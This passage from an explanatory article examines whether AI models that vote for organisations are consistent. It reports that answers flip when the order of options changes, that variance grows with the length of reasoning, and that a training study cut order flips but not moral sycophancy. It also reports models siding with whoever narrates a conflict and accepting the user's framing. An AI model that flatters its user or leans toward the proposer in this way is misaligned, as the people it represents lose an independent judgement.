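|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The flip rate is always twice the variance, so it doesn't show whether a model is usually right or usually wrong. For example, the model in the last row votes incorrectly every time, so its flip rate is zero.

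Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even within a single question, answers with more reasoning than usual were more erratic, though about equally accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample.

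Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, the share of error from variance fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Larger models made fewer errors overall, so this share can rise even as performance improves. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias.

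The researchers equate misalignment with bias. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and that bias could dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong objective. A vote on a contested policy is closer to that second situation, and it often has no agreed right answer against which to measure bias.

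Variance alone is not evidence that a model's goals differ from its users', but it can still make the model a bad representative. Members who delegate their votes expect a judgement on each proposal, not a random result. Averaging votes across runs doesn't help once a DAO has made a payment that another run would have refused.

What counts as variance also depends on what the tester averages over. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, so it appeared to have no preference when its answers were averaged over both orders, even though it always chose whichever option came first. An official who controls the order of a ballot can use this kind of variance to favor one option, just as a proposer who can resubmit can use random approvals to improve the chance of passing. Variance therefore deserves as much concern as misalignment when someone with an interest in the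 result can choose the wording, the order or the number of tries.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can train a model to flip less often, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found in October 2026 that this doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. They trained the smaller Gemma 4 model on 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism, then compared every pair of its own arguments in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order, and training rewarded the arguments that won.

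The researchers compared the model before and after training on separate tests, and also tried giving the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
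| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No matching test |

The second row measures moral sycophancy. The model reads about a conflict from one person's point of view and then from the other's, and fails if it supports the narrator both times. A voting model faces a similar situation, because the proposer usually writes the text the model reads. Training more than halved the order flips but left moral sycophancy almost unchanged.

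De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching firm verdicts learns to rely on whatever premise the prompt supplies. The four examples fit that explanation, since they nearly eliminated order flips, but the model then accepted the user's framing more than five times as often. The examples also reduced sycophancy, so consistency and independence don't always trade off.

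The gain in consistency didn't carry over to judging, either. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the order flips may be run-to-run variation. The model also scored its own acceptance of framing, although scores from a larger Gemma model also showed the increase. Even so, the experiment shows that an organisation can't infer sound judgement from a low order-flip rate. A developer who advertises steadier votes should also report how often the model sides with the proposer and how often it gets known cases right.

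### How inconsistent people are

In an experiment by Moore and colleagues, 84 people answered related questions less consistently than Llama 3, although the scoring favoured the models. The experiment covered different questions within one survey, so it doesn't show how often people change their answer to the same question months later.

The order of options also affects how people vote on real ballots, which is one reason election officials in some places rotate candidates' names. Order affects survey answers too, and Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders partly because order effects are well known from experiments with people.

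Professionals often disagree with one another. The two vets in the earlier example reached different verdicts on seven of 60 dogs' eyes. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues checked their judge against a set of arguments that three experts had rated for quality. The correlation between any two experts' ratings (Kendall's τ) was between 0.43 and 0.55, which means that, ignoring ties, they agreed on which of two arguments was better about 71% to 77% of the time. The larger Gemma model agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But a flip is a model disagreeing with itself, and an expert who differed from every colleague could still give the same rating each time.

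People are inconsistent too, so it is unreasonable to demand a flip rate of zero from a model. A careful person might also change their vote on a near-tie, and an organisation may be better off if the model replaces a less consistent reviewer.

The fact that people are inconsistent too is a weaker excuse when one model casts many votes. If being listed first sways two in every 100 voters, it adds two percentage points to a candidate's share, but if it sways a model that votes for all 100, it decides the election. Even delegates that appear separate may run on the same model and share its errors. Fund managers already vote for thousands of investors, so it is fair to compare a model in that role with a fund manager, who has duties to clients and has to answer for a reversal, rather than with an individual voter, who may choose a candidate for any reason.

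Models are also much easier to test than residents. Before the vote, a city can ask a model to fill in the same ballot 20 times with the projects in a different order each time, which it could not ask of its residents. It can then refuse to use the model if the results change too much.
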